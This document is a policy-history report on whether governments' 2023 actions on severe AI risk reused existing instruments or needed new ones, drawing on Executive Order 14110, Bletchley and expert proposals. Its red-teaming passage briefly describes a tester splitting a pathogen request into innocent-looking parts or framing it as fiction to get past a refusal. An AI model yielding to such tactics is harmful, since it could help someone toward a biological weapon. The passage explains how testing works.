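# Whether the 2023 turn in AI policy needed new policy instruments or reused existing ones

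## What governments did in 2023 and the explanation at stake

In 2023 several governments began to act on severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes human control. This turn in policy followed the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Little more than a year later, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the European Union had adopted or agreed measures on the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

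Governments had discussed AI before 2023. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the subject through the documents of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. After hardly mentioning AI for more than three decades, the documents took it up again in 2016, mainly as a source of economic growth. In 2018 the group's leaders committed to encouraging industry to address safety, misuse, bias, liability and many other issues, but AI was not a central subject at the 2021 and 2022 summits. An explanation of the 2023 turn has to show why so little of this discussion led to action on the gravest risks until that year, when a good deal of it did within months.

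### The measures in date order

- 24 April: in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers announced an initial £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which was to build national capability in large AI models. The government had made the taskforce itself public in March.
- 13 July: the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other state bodies published interim measures on generative AI services for the public, in force from 15 August.
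- 21 July: seven companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on testing, security and disclosure, which survive in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy.
- 30 October: President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), printed in the Federal Register, which among much else ordered compulsory reports from developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.
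- 1 November: at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint statement on advanced AI, published as the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).
- 1 November: Vice-President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* reported. Its home was to be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency.
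- 2 November: the British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body for testing advanced models, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.
- 8 December: negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states struck a deal on the AI Act, with extra scrutiny for the most advanced models, as Arab News' *EU reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023) recorded.

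Some of these dates are less exact than they look. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already announced the British institute on 26 October, according to a letter from his technology secretary to a House of Lords committee chair (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The White House added eight companies to its original seven on 12 September (White House, 2023, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*). The December deal was provisional because Parliament and Council still had to approve it, and the rules on general-purpose models would apply only twelve months after the law entered into force (European Commission, *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*).

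The measures also differed greatly in how binding they were. The company commitments carried no penalty, and the White House presented them as "an important bridge to government action". The Bletchley statement created no duties for developers. The American order and the Chinese measures, by contrast, imposed requirements on companies.

### Compute, frontier models and red teaming

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers, using large quantities of data, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process uses. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation.

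Executive Order 14110 used compute thresholds, which are amounts of computation or computing capacity above which a legal duty or control applies. Its reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in total (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and to computing clusters with a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. The total is easy to confuse with the speed. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. Real clusters fall short of their maximum, and at a third of it the same training run would take about five weeks. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model yet to test.

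A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The Bletchley Declaration described frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition is relative, so a model can leave the frontier without changing, because better ones arrive. The American order used a different term, "dual-use foundation model", and defined it by fixed features: training on broad data, at least tens of billions of parameters, and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Officials can't quickly sort models using either definition, which is one reason for wanting a number such as 10²⁶ as a stand-in.

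Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. For example, a tester might ask a model for help growing a dangerous pathogen and, if it refuses, split the request into innocent-looking parts or present it as fiction. The definition in the Federal Register text covers discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse. When a red team finds no problems, testers with more time or skill might still find some.

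### The explanation and its rivals

A policy instrument is a means by which a government acts, such as a reporting duty, a licence, a voluntary agreement or a testing body. One explanation for why governments neglected catastrophic AI risk before 2023 is that they had no usable instrument for it. This report calls that the lack-of-levers explanation. If it is right, a minister who took the risk seriously in 2021 would have found no law that applied to AI developers, no test for their models and no office to run one.

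If the explanation is right, the historical record should show that the tools governments used in 2023 were unavailable before 30 November 2022, and that something new, perhaps a statute or a measuring technique, then made them available. If the tools were already available, governments could have used them earlier but didn't, and their neglect must have another cause.

Three rival explanations place it elsewhere:

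- Lack of attention: severe AI risk was not among the things that ministers and senior officials spent time on.
- Lack of belief: officials had come across the warnings and thought them wrong, or too distant to matter.
- Lack of political will: officials accepted that the risk was real but judged that acting on it would cost too much in money, industry support or national advantage.

Checking the age of the tools can distinguish the lack-of-levers explanation from these three, but it cannot distinguish the three from one another. ChatGPT changed both attention and belief in the same months. Kraus reports a Pew survey in which 58 percent of American adults had heard of the product within four months, and writes that the world "woke up" to AI in early 2023 and that some people found the pace frightening. A government that used an old legal power in July 2023 might have just noticed the problem,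 just come to believe in it, or just found that voters would thank it for acting, and the power would be equally old in each case.

The release date is still a sensible cutoff, since it comes before all of the measures listed above. It favours the rival explanations in one respect, because work already under way on 30 November 2022 counts as early even if it was months from completion, and a half-drafted law is of little use as a policy instrument. Whether the prediction holds therefore depends on what "available" means.

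### When a tool counts as available

In a hypothetical town, residents complain about a nightclub. National law lets the council punish excessive noise at night, and a council by-law sets a decibel limit at the property boundary. But the council owns no sound meter, and none of its inspectors works after six o'clock. The council's lawyer would say that the town has a tool against noise and the nightclub's neighbours would disagree, though both would be describing the town correctly.

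What the lawyer and the neighbours disagree about is which parts of a tool have to be in place. An instrument needs four things before a government can use it:

- Legal power: a constitution, statute or other source of authority lets the government take the step. A voluntary agreement needs very little of this and a compulsory report needs a good deal.
- A written design: someone has set down what the instrument requires, of whom, and when. The by-law with its decibel limit is a written design.
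- Technical means: there is a working way to apply the design, such as the sound meter, or for AI a method of counting training compute or of testing a model for dangerous abilities.
- Staff and money: people with the right skills have the job of running the instrument, and a budget pays for them.

The nightclub case meets the requirements of legal power and written design but fails the other two. Many real instruments start out similarly incomplete. Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register text, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers, including the results of red-team tests, and gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for those tests. The reports could begin six months before the official guidelines existed. This gap delayed only part of the instrument, because in the meantime the order asked companies for the results of any tests they had run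 in a few named areas, including biological weapons and self-replication.

Some gaps are also harder to fill than others. The town can buy a sound meter in a week and pay an inspector overtime from next month. If national law gave it no power over noise, it might wait years for parliament to grant that power. So how long a government would have taken to fill a gap in 2022, and who could have filled it, matter more than whether it lacked one of the four requirements.

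Suppose a government in 2021 had the law and the method but no staff. The lack-of-levers explanation would treat the missing staff as the reason for inaction, but it is at least as plausible that the staff were missing because nobody with a budget cared. According to the UK government's press release on the new institute, the taskforce spent four months building the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. A gap that closes in four months once a prime minister wants it closed is weak evidence for the lack-of-levers explanation. A gap in technical means can be stronger evidence, because money and orders do not always produce a valid test on demand.

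### Old instruments and new goals

Even if an instrument met the requirements before the date, governments might have altered it so much in 2023 that it should count as new. To describe such changes, we can use a distinction from the political scientist Peter Hall's (1993) *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, a study of British economic policy from 1970 to 1989. Hall divided any policy into its goals, the instruments that serve them, and the settings of those instruments. In his example, the goal is to relieve the financial problems of the elderly, the instrument is an old-age pension, and the setting is the level of benefit.

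Hall sorted policy changes by how many of these components change. First order change alters only the settings, as most adjustments in the annual British budget did. Second order change adopts a new instrument but keeps the overall goals, as when the government introduced "cash limits" in 1976 to control public spending. Third order change is rare and replaces the settings, instruments and goals. Hall's example is Britain's move from Keynesian policy, which steers total demand in the economy, to monetarist policy, which concentrates on the supply of money.

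Goals, instruments and settings can each change or stay the same, which gives eight combinations, one of which is no change. Hall's three orders cover three of the other seven. None of them covers an old instrument that serves a new goal, probably because this did not happen in his British cases, where the instruments and settings changed when the goals did. The table adds this case, with pension examples that extend his.

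| What changes | Hall's term | Pension example | Reused or new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settings | First order | The benefit goes up | Reused |
| Instrument and settings | Second order | Free housing replaces the pension | New |
| Goal, instrument and settings | Third order | Job training for the young replaces the pension | New |
| Goal, perhaps settings | None | The pension now pays older workers to retire early and free up jobs | Reused, for a new purpose |

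The British taskforce belongs in the bottom row. The UK government modelled it on the taskforce that had handled COVID-19 vaccines, so the form already existed. Its aims in April were mostly economic, including AI adoption, public procurement and productivity. In November its successor took on testing models for dangers up to and including "humanity losing control of AI completely".

A borrowed tool of this kind counts as reuse. It is evidence against the lack-of-levers explanation because the instrument already existed and the goal was missing, which inattention or disbelief would explain. However, a power that a legislature granted for one purpose may not extend to another. Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defence. The law's age does not settle whether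 it gives the government the power to demand an AI company's test results.

The answer can also depend on how broadly an instrument is described. A broad enough description makes everything in 2023 old, since states have long demanded reports from companies, while a narrow enough one makes everything new, including the number 10²⁶. The four requirements help to fix the level of description. A number in a rule is merely a setting if officials could change it with the law, measuring method and staff they already had, but it belongs to a new instrument if it is useless without a new statute or a new way of measuring.

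## The case that governments had no tools to use

The people who said most plainly that usable tools were missing worked outside government and wanted to influence it. Luke Muehlhauser led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. Since about 2015 the organisation had struggled to spend money in this field as fast as it wanted, and he explained why in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). He wrote for readers who shared his longtermism, the view that effects on the far future deserve great moral weight, and stressed that the opinions were his own.

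### Goals that might do harm

Muehlhauser's main difficulty was choosing "intermediate goals", which are narrower than "prevent an AI catastrophe" and broader than a single project. In global health, a cheaper malaria vaccine would be one. He wrote that he and his colleagues lacked the "strategic clarity and forecasting ability" to know which of these goals in AI governance would be worth the money, or even which would do more good than harm. After hundreds of hours discussing candidates with experienced people in the field, he found "very little consensus" among them, and possibly less than a few years before. They disagreed even on whether faster or slower progress in AI would make a catastrophe less likely.

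A disagreement that basic can change whether a policy seems helpful or harmful. In early 2022, Muehlhauser weakly favoured public subsidies for making computer chips. By April 2023 he leaned towards thinking them harmful, because they would probably bring dangerous AI sooner, though he thought more analysis might change his mind again. The US government could subsidise chip factories, but he was unsure whether it should.

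In 2021 he therefore advised people who shared his concerns to build skills and credibility they could use in a later "AI crunch time", which he guessed would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 if it came this century. He did already consider a few goals clearly worthwhile, including particular lines of research on making AI systems do what their designers want, and wider awareness of how hard it is to be highly confident that a complex system is safe. Neither goal specified what a government should require of AI developers.

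Open Philanthropy also commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to reduce the uncertainty. In October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, researchers at the think tank sent questions to 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable, and 107 replied. The questions included how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. The researchers left the findings out of their public announcement in March 2023 but shared a summary on request, with rules about what readers could pass on. In July they opened the survey folder to anyone with the link but kept the rules.

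Before ChatGPT appeared, people in the field could name 53 goals that a funder might support, and the largest uncertainty was which ones deserved support. But the researchers defined each goal as less specific than an actual intervention, so the goals still needed much more detail before they could serve as draft rules.

### Twelve ideas and a shortage of detail

In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published on 17 April 2023, Muehlhauser (2023) listed policies that he tentatively thought would help. They included a licence for developing frontier models, tracking of the most advanced chips, safety tests with some involvement from an independent auditor, mandatory reporting of AI incidents, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly.

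He warned that none of the ideas on the list had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might turn out to do harm. To his knowledge, none had been "worked out in enough detail to allow for immediate implementation", although experts had begun drafting the details of most.

The best evidence for the lack-of-levers explanation comes from Muehlhauser, whose job was to know what proposals existed and who wanted governments to act. Four and a half months after ChatGPT's release, he still couldn't name one that an official could have put into effect immediately. A minister looking in 2021 would presumably have found less.

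In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen opposed much of Muehlhauser's list and complained that he could not tell what one item meant. Muehlhauser had proposed restricting access to models through APIs, the interfaces by which outside programs send requests to a model. Cowen asked who would face the restriction, a question that a civil servant drafting the rule would also have needed to ask.

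Others in the field remembered a similar shortage. In online discussions during 2023, one participant wrote that until recently people working on AI governance had very few requests to make of governments, and invited anyone who disagreed to share good lists of requests from before 2022. Such lists exist, though their quality is debatable. Another recalled being pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, and uneasy about colleagues who sought positions of power without knowing what they would do with them. A second-hand account described someone who had been gaining influence in government but left to do research because the field had given them almost nothing to ask for.

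One reply in these discussions disputed that the shortage had ended. Its writer thought that people had mostly become willing to share thoughts they already had, and that the public proposals of 2023 were hardly closer than earlier ones to the text of a bill, an executive order or a treaty. Such text is unattractive for researchers to write because the drafter has to choose an agency and give it a task, and can't list the considerations that might overturn the recommendation, as an academic can.

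If that reply is right, it weakens the explanation it seems to support. Governments behaved very differently in 2023 than in 2021, and proposals that were equally vague in both years can't account for the difference. Muehlhauser's post fits this reading, since by his account the demand for ideas came before his list. He wrote that none of the twelve ideas was original to him, and that he published them because many people had been asking him for ideas after the recent advances in AI.

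### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Governments had no tools" can mean at least three things, and each denies a different one of the four requirements for a usable instrument:

- Governments had no legal power over AI developers.
- Nobody had written down a proposal in enough detail to carry out.
- Nobody could measure whether a model was dangerous.

The testimony contains little about the fourth requirement, staff and money. Muehlhauser complained of a shortage of longtermists, of whom he estimated there were a few thousand in the world, but a government can staff an inspection office without them.

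The claim about legal power is the weakest of the three, at least for the United States. In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) reviewed ten ways the US government could influence AI under existing laws. They judged that it was already using research funding, limits on foreign investment, and export controls (licence requirements for sending certain goods or technology abroad) in this area, and would probably go further. They thought it unlikely to use most of the others unless concern about national security rose substantially. Muehlhauser almost certainly knew of this work, since Fischer and colleagues thank him for his comments on it.

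The claim does hold for the most ambitious instruments. According to LawAI's legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a full system for tracking and licensing advanced models and their hardware would almost certainly need new legislation, though existing powers might achieve some of its aims. Requiring a licence to develop frontier models, the fourth of Muehlhauser's ideas, would therefore probably have required Congress to pass a new law.

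The second claim, that nobody had a worked-out proposal, has much better support, but the evidence is limited in scope. Muehlhauser was describing the American policies he knew of that were aimed at the gravest risks, not what the European Commission or the Chinese authorities had on file. Some of the shortage was also due to limited access to existing ideas. Between mid-2022 and early 2023, Abi Olvera collected 443 policy ideas for a database she built with Rethink Priorities, drawing on public reports, private correspondence and many private Google Docs. She loosely rated each idea on qualities such as expected impact, feasibility and specificity, but warned that most of the ratings were quick judgements and that some of the ideas might do harm.

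Olvera and Rethink Priorities then restricted access to the ideas to people already working in the field, especially those at institutions focused on the most serious risks. They did this partly because outsiders might misunderstand an idea, or act on one that few people in the field favoured. Only a few of the ideas were fully public. An official without the right contacts could not have used a proposal kept in a private document. But in that case the tool already existed, and the problem was that its advocates had kept it to themselves.

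The evidence for the third claim, about measurement, is mixed. Muehlhauser wanted the government to fund research on evaluating models, but warned that loosely specified funding could widen the gap between what AI systems could do and the methods for checking them. As an example of the testing he had in mind, he cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4, a model released in March 2023, after ChatGPT.

Experts quickly came to agree that developers should run tests. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey, and 51 replied. About 98 percent of respondents at least somewhat agreed that the leading companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, admit outside auditors and carry out red teaming. Muehlhauser had described far more disagreement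 in 2021, but he had asked the much harder question of which goals for governance would improve the long-run future. Respondents to the 2023 survey could favour testing for dangerous capabilities without believing that anyone yet had a reliable test.

The measurement gap matters more for some instruments than for others. A licence that depends on passing a safety test is useless without a valid test, but a duty to report large training runs requires only that someone measure the computation or its cost. Muehlhauser himself offered a compute threshold as the simpler option. The government could control models trained with more computation than, for example, $1 billion could buy at 2023 prices. Officials could then identify which developers to question, though the threshold would not measure how dangerous a model was.

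### From the advocates' doubts to the governments' inaction

Muehlhauser, the survey respondents and the forum participants were mostly funders, researchers and advocates. They can report what they would have asked for, but they are less well placed to explain why a minister didn't act, because few of them were present when ministers made decisions.

These sources are also less independent of one another than they may appear. Muehlhauser worked for the organisation that commissioned the survey, the survey was among the largest sources for Olvera's database, and the forum participant who remembered few requests cited Muehlhauser's post in support. People who asked governments for little before 2023 also have some reason to remember that there was little worth asking for. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among unconnected people would be, though this is no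 reason to think anyone was dishonest. Muehlhauser was open about his position, including his unpaid seat on the board of the AI company Anthropic.

Even if their memories are accurate, not knowing what would help does not show that governments could not act. Muehlhauser wanted goals that would clearly improve the long-run outcome of a technology that did not yet exist, and he was right to worry about causing harm by accident. Officials usually work to a less demanding standard. A security official who wants to know which companies are training very large models can ask for that information without first deciding whether faster or slower progress is safer.

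What the US government was doing at the time supports the same conclusion. Fischer and colleagues describe presidents blocking Chinese purchases of American chip makers, and officials examining visa applications from Chinese researchers more closely. Nobody had settled the longtermists' questions when the government took these steps. It had its own goal of keeping sensitive technology from a rival, and it used existing powers to pursue it.

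Defenders of the lack-of-levers explanation can answer that this proves their point. Officials knew what to do about China because they could draw on decades of practice in using export controls and investment reviews against rivals. They had no such practice for catastrophic accidents or misuse, and officials can rarely use a power if nobody has told them how to apply it. For example, when Fischer and colleagues examined the Defense Production Act in March 2021, they wrote that it was "difficult to imagine why and how" the government would apply it to AI. Their summary suggests that the government could give its orders for AI chips priority or recruit leading researchers into a reserve of civilian experts for emergencies. Two and a half years later, President Biden relied on the same law to demand safety information from developers. If eight specialists in AI policy found it hard to see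 a use for the law, a busy official could easily have missed one.

That answer is partly right. It explains why a particular power might go unused, and it treats the missing written design as a real obstacle rather than an excuse. But it also assumes that someone in government would have acted on good advice if they had received it. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath recount that Orpheus, a pseudonymous advocate, held between 50 and 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. Orpheus got the meetings largely by sending a mass email, and doubted that this would have worked as well for another subject. The staffers' new interest and the advocates' new proposals arrived in the same months, so this account alone cannot show whether a lack of interest or a lack of proposals had delayed action.

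The speed of what followed is better evidence. Muehlhauser wrote on 17 April 2023 that no proposal was ready. Little more than six months later, Executive Order 14110 contained a reporting duty detailed enough to carry out. Experts had been drafting details in private, so a government that started in 2021 might well have needed longer. But it would not have needed to wait for the experts to agree. Muehlhauser had noted in April that many experts supported each idea on his list and many opposed it, and the administration still wrote its order.

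## The case that the tools existed and attention was missing

Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, recalled the measures of 2023 as a continuation of earlier work. In an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, on 9 December 2024, transcribed in *International AI Policy*, he pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House paper, and the controls on exports of advanced chips to China, both from October 2022. "So we were thinking about this before ChatGPT," he said. He described Executive Order 14110 as taking much of the blueprint's vision, narrowing it and "making it more concrete".

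If he is right, the White House had people, ideas and some legal powers before the public took an interest, and lacked only enough concern at the top to apply them to severe AI risk. Speaking about power supplies for data centres, Buchanan said that once the president's chief of staff cares about something, "the government does move much faster".

The blueprint only weakly supports this view. Its five principles cover matters such as algorithmic discrimination, data privacy and access to a human decision-maker. They include testing before release, but mainly for harm to the people an automated system affects, and they don't contain a duty for developers to report large training runs. Buchanan said little about how the order's drafters arrived at that duty. He was also speaking with 42 days left in the administration and hoped its successor would keep much of the policy, so he had a reason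 to present it as steady and uncontroversial.

The chip controls are better evidence, because officials adopted them without any public outcry about AI. By Buchanan's account, a small group that included him saw that advanced AI depended heavily on computing power and that the United States and its partners held a strong position in supplying it. They took this argument to the national security adviser and the president at a time when AI was not "on everyone's radar". Buchanan had argued for the importance of computing power as a professor, before he joined the government. So in 2022 the White House already had people who understood one of the main elements of the 2023 measures and could take their case to the president, but they applied that understanding to a different problem, China's military.

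The interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked whether they had also foreseen the more general models that were coming. Buchanan would not speak for his colleagues, but said he had long been certain that frontier AI was important for national security. National security covers many concerns, so his answer does not establish that anyone in the group was thinking about a model that escapes human control.

He also said that the government has "very little control over what companies put out in the United States", which strongly supports the lack-of-levers explanation. He contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, space technology and the early internet. The Defense Department had largely paid for those, so officials understood and could shape them, whereas private companies pay for frontier AI. But controlling what companies release is much harder than finding out what they are building, and in the 2023 order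 the government mainly asked developers for information.

### Solutions that wait for a problem

A government can ignore a usable idea for years and then adopt it within months. The political scientist John Kingdon explained how in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on US health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He described three "streams" that run mostly independently of one another:

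- Problems: officials come to see some condition as a problem that needs action, often because of a disaster or a change in a statistic they follow.
- Policies: specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups draft, criticise and recombine proposals, usually with little public notice.
- Politics: elections, the public mood and organised pressure change what leaders want to do.

Major change becomes likely when problems, policy proposals and politics come together in what Kingdon called a policy window. People who have promoted a proposal for years, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, then present it as the answer to whatever problem has just caught the government's attention. The solution is therefore often older than the problem. Windows tend to close quickly, because the crisis fades, the people in office change or nobody has a workable proposal ready.

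The events of 2023 fit the attention account well. ChatGPT made advanced AI look like a problem, and public unease gave politicians a reason to respond. On this account, officials then took up proposals from earlier years.

Kingdon's theory is more demanding than this account. He held that a proposal survives among specialists only if it looks technically feasible, fits their values and seems likely to win acceptance from the public and politicians at a tolerable cost. A published idea may be far from meeting these conditions. If that was true of every idea about severe AI risk in 2022, the policy stream was nearly empty, and the theory would support the explanation that policy tools were lacking.

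Kingdon's theory doesn't separate the three rival explanations either. It holds that a condition becomes a problem only once people think the government should do something about it, which takes belief as well as attention. Political will belongs mostly to the politics stream. The theory can explain why old tools came into use in 2023, but it leaves open whether officials in 2021 hadn't heard the warnings or had heard and ignored them.

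### What specialists had proposed by 2021

Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, called hardware a "tangible point of control for those seeking to find levers". He argued that chip production is more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and less able to evade regulation. He named export controls, trade policy and industrial policy to secure a supply of chips as existing tools, and suggested that new rules or standards might favour particular chip designs. He worried about mass surveillance, unemployment and conflict between states, and warned that the opportunity might pass if researchers learned to train good models with less computation. His conclusion contained no threshold or reporting duty, so an official who read the paper in 2018 would still have had to devise the rule.

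*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) was more specific. Its 59 authors, from AI companies, universities and think tanks, made ten recommendations to help outsiders check what developers claimed about their systems. Among other things, the paper recommended that developers run red-team exercises and share their methods, pay outsiders who find bias or safety flaws, and exchange incident reports. It also recommended that a coalition set up a task force on independent audits, and that at least one laboratory measure the computing power used for a single project in great detail, to find out whether others could do the same.

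They addressed only one of the ten recommendations squarely to governments, calling for more computing power for academics, who could then test companies' claims. They also mentioned firmer measures, including an audit body with government-backed power to punish, which was one of four forms that auditing might take. Another was that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could extend their existing identity checks on customers to catch misuse of AI. The 2023 order included a similar idea for foreign customers who train large models.

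Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that the methods were immature. There were no settled techniques for auditing AI, few developers had the skills for red teaming, and laboratories had no standard way to report computation. A bare count of operations can mislead, for example, because an 8-bit operation needs different hardware from a 64-bit one. Detailed accounting would also cost money and might not be useful, so Brundage and colleagues did not advocate requiring "uniformly comprehensive compute reporting".

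Meanwhile, the US Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its final report, published in March 2021, was much closer to official text. It had 16 sections and came with draft legislation and executive orders, according to *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021), a law firm's newsletter. Its "Blueprints for Action" listed concrete steps for departments and agencies. VentureBeat reported that, at publication, Schmidt and other commissioners saw the next task as selling these ideas to decision-makers, the role Kingdon assigns to policy entrepreneurs.

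Some of the commission's recommendations resemble parts of the 2023 turn. NIST had already written a federal plan for AI standards in 2019 (NIST, 2022), and the commission wanted it to supply standards, metrics and tools for judging AI models and to update them regularly. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), another law firm, listed this request beside one for Congress to require AI risk assessment reports. Those reports would come from federal agencies such as the FBI, whereas the 2023 order demanded information from private developers. NSCAI's *Defending America in the AI Era* likewise discusses red teaming for the government's own AI systems, including those it bought from companies. The commission took some very large dangers seriously, such as the strategic risks of AI-enabled weapons, but its *Final Report Executive Summary* gives its two main aims as defending the country against AI-related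 threats and winning a technology competition.

The commission's record shows that Congress could act on AI before ChatGPT when it had detailed recommendations. Dakota Digital Academy's *AI Security* counts more than 19 of the commission's recommendations in the defence act for the 2021 fiscal year. The paper credits them to the final report, but the act became law two months before that report appeared and must have drawn on the commission's earlier work.

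*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of Anthropic, proposed that governments themselves continuously measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems. Its eight suggested pilot projects included competitions to reveal progress in a field, a national record of harm from AI systems, and monitoring of who controlled the talent, data and computing power. Whittlestone and Clark noted that language models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so officials who watched where companies used large amounts of it could learn early who was likely to build powerful systems.

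The authors' minimal proposal was for a team inside an existing agency to start on some of this with modest extra funding. They left detailed recommendations until they had talked to policymakers. They argued that governments should rely on what an ordinary customer could learn and should not seek privileged access to company information, although they allowed for confidential exchanges about security threats. The American order later went beyond that limit. Under the authors' proposal, officials would estimate training compute largely from published papers.

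Whittlestone and Clark thanked Muehlhauser and Matt Clifford for comments. Clifford, a technology investor, became the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit in 2023. At least one person close to the British measures therefore knew these ideas two years earlier, though the acknowledgement does not show that he carried them into government.

| Proposal | Nearest measure of 2023 | How ready it was | Aimed at catastrophe? |
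| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hwang | Compute thresholds | A direction only | No |
| Brundage and colleagues | Voluntary company commitments | Enough for a pledge, too little for a law | Partly, among other harms |
| NSCAI | US AI Safety Institute at NIST | Draft laws and orders | Partly, mostly through defence |
| Whittlestone and Clark | British taskforce and institute | Enough to start a pilot | Partly, as one use of monitoring |

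The forum participant who remembered very few requests from before 2022 was therefore wrong about the number, but closer to right if only high-quality requests count. Of these four sources, only the commission supplied draft laws and orders, and its testing proposals dealt mainly with the government's own use of AI. The researchers who worked more closely on catastrophic risk had got only as far as pledges and pilot projects.

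Their proposals were still usable where a government needed little more than a pledge or a pilot. In 2020, a president could have invited the leading companies to the White House and asked them to promise red teaming, rewards for finding flaws and information sharing, all of which were on the list from Brundage and colleagues. The companies' promises of July 2023 covered all three. The list had by then been public for more than three years, although in 2020 the tests would have been cruder and fewer people could have run them. A British minister could likewise have hired a small monitoring team in 2021. Neither step required a new law, and all that seems to have been missing was someone in office who wanted to take it.

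The reporting duty fits less well with the claim that the tools existed and attention was missing. Brundage and colleagues and Whittlestone and Clark came close to proposing one, but neither did. Brundage and colleagues objected to requiring precise accounting from everyone, which matters less here because the order demanded a rough total from the few largest developers. Whittlestone and Clark had a broader reservation about privileged access to company information in general. The 2023 order therefore went further than either group had recommended.

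### What would count against the attention account

The attention account risks being impossible to disprove. If a government didn't act on severe AI risk, supporters of the account can say that officials weren't paying attention. If there is proof that officials were, supporters can say that those officials were junior or were thinking about a different AI problem. To test the account, a historian would have to measure attention separately from action, for example by counting the meetings, hearings and staff that a government devoted to severe AI risk in 2021 before checking whether it acted.

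The strongest evidence against this case would be a record of senior officials who took the risk seriously before November 2022, looked for a policy measure and gave up because they couldn't find one. The second-hand story of the person who was gaining influence in government but left because they had nothing to ask for is evidence of this kind. A single unconfirmed story is weak evidence, but several confirmed ones would be strong evidence.

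Whittlestone and Clark's diagnosis also counts somewhat against the attention account. They wrote in 2021 that advances in AI had taken governments by surprise, and that officials lacked the means to step in early enough to prevent harm. They predicted that without better monitoring, some AI product would catch policymakers off guard and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". On their view, governments would be unprepared when they suddenly began paying attention. But governments could have started building the monitoring tools at once. In Whittlestone and Clark's account, governments lacked these tools because they had not invested in them, which inattention would explain.

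If the tools were ready, action should have followed attention quickly, while a long delay spent on design would suggest that they weren't. The American order came exactly eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The company commitments, which needed less drafting and no statutory power over developers, came more than three months before the order. This timing is roughly what one would expect if some instruments were nearly ready and others still needed months of work. It doesn't fit a government that had to start from nothing or one that already had a finished reporting duty.

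The chip controls are harder to explain if public attention made the difference, because a few well-placed officials obtained a major decision without it. Their success suggests that policy depends on which problems senior people have in mind, and that public excitement is only one way to make them think about a problem. Buchanan and his colleagues were already paying close attention to AI in 2022, and some of them probably knew the arguments about catastrophic risk. If they knew those arguments and still did not act, the explanation is belief, political will or the weaker control that Buchanan said the government had over companies at home, rather than a lack of attention.

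### Political will or research in 2026

In 2026 an advocate who runs a think tank argued, in an online discussion among people concerned about AI risk, that the main obstacle to action was still a lack of political will, not a lack of research. The advocate said that many senior policymakers had never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI, and that most meetings had to begin with the basics. Governments had also not adopted familiar measures, such as compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from ordering the parts of a dangerous virus. People had long advocated screening, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but it was still not mandatory. If the obstacle were a lack of good designs, one would expect governments to have at least adopted the designs they already had.

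The advocate admitted to having a stake in the conclusion, since the think tank does the kind of work the argument favours. The observations also come from one person's meetings, mostly in Europe and international bodies. Some of them suggest that officials were paying attention but were sceptical. After a powerful new model raised alarm in 2026, officials the advocate met were willing to worry about cyber attacks but not about other risks, and some asked whether the rest was hype.

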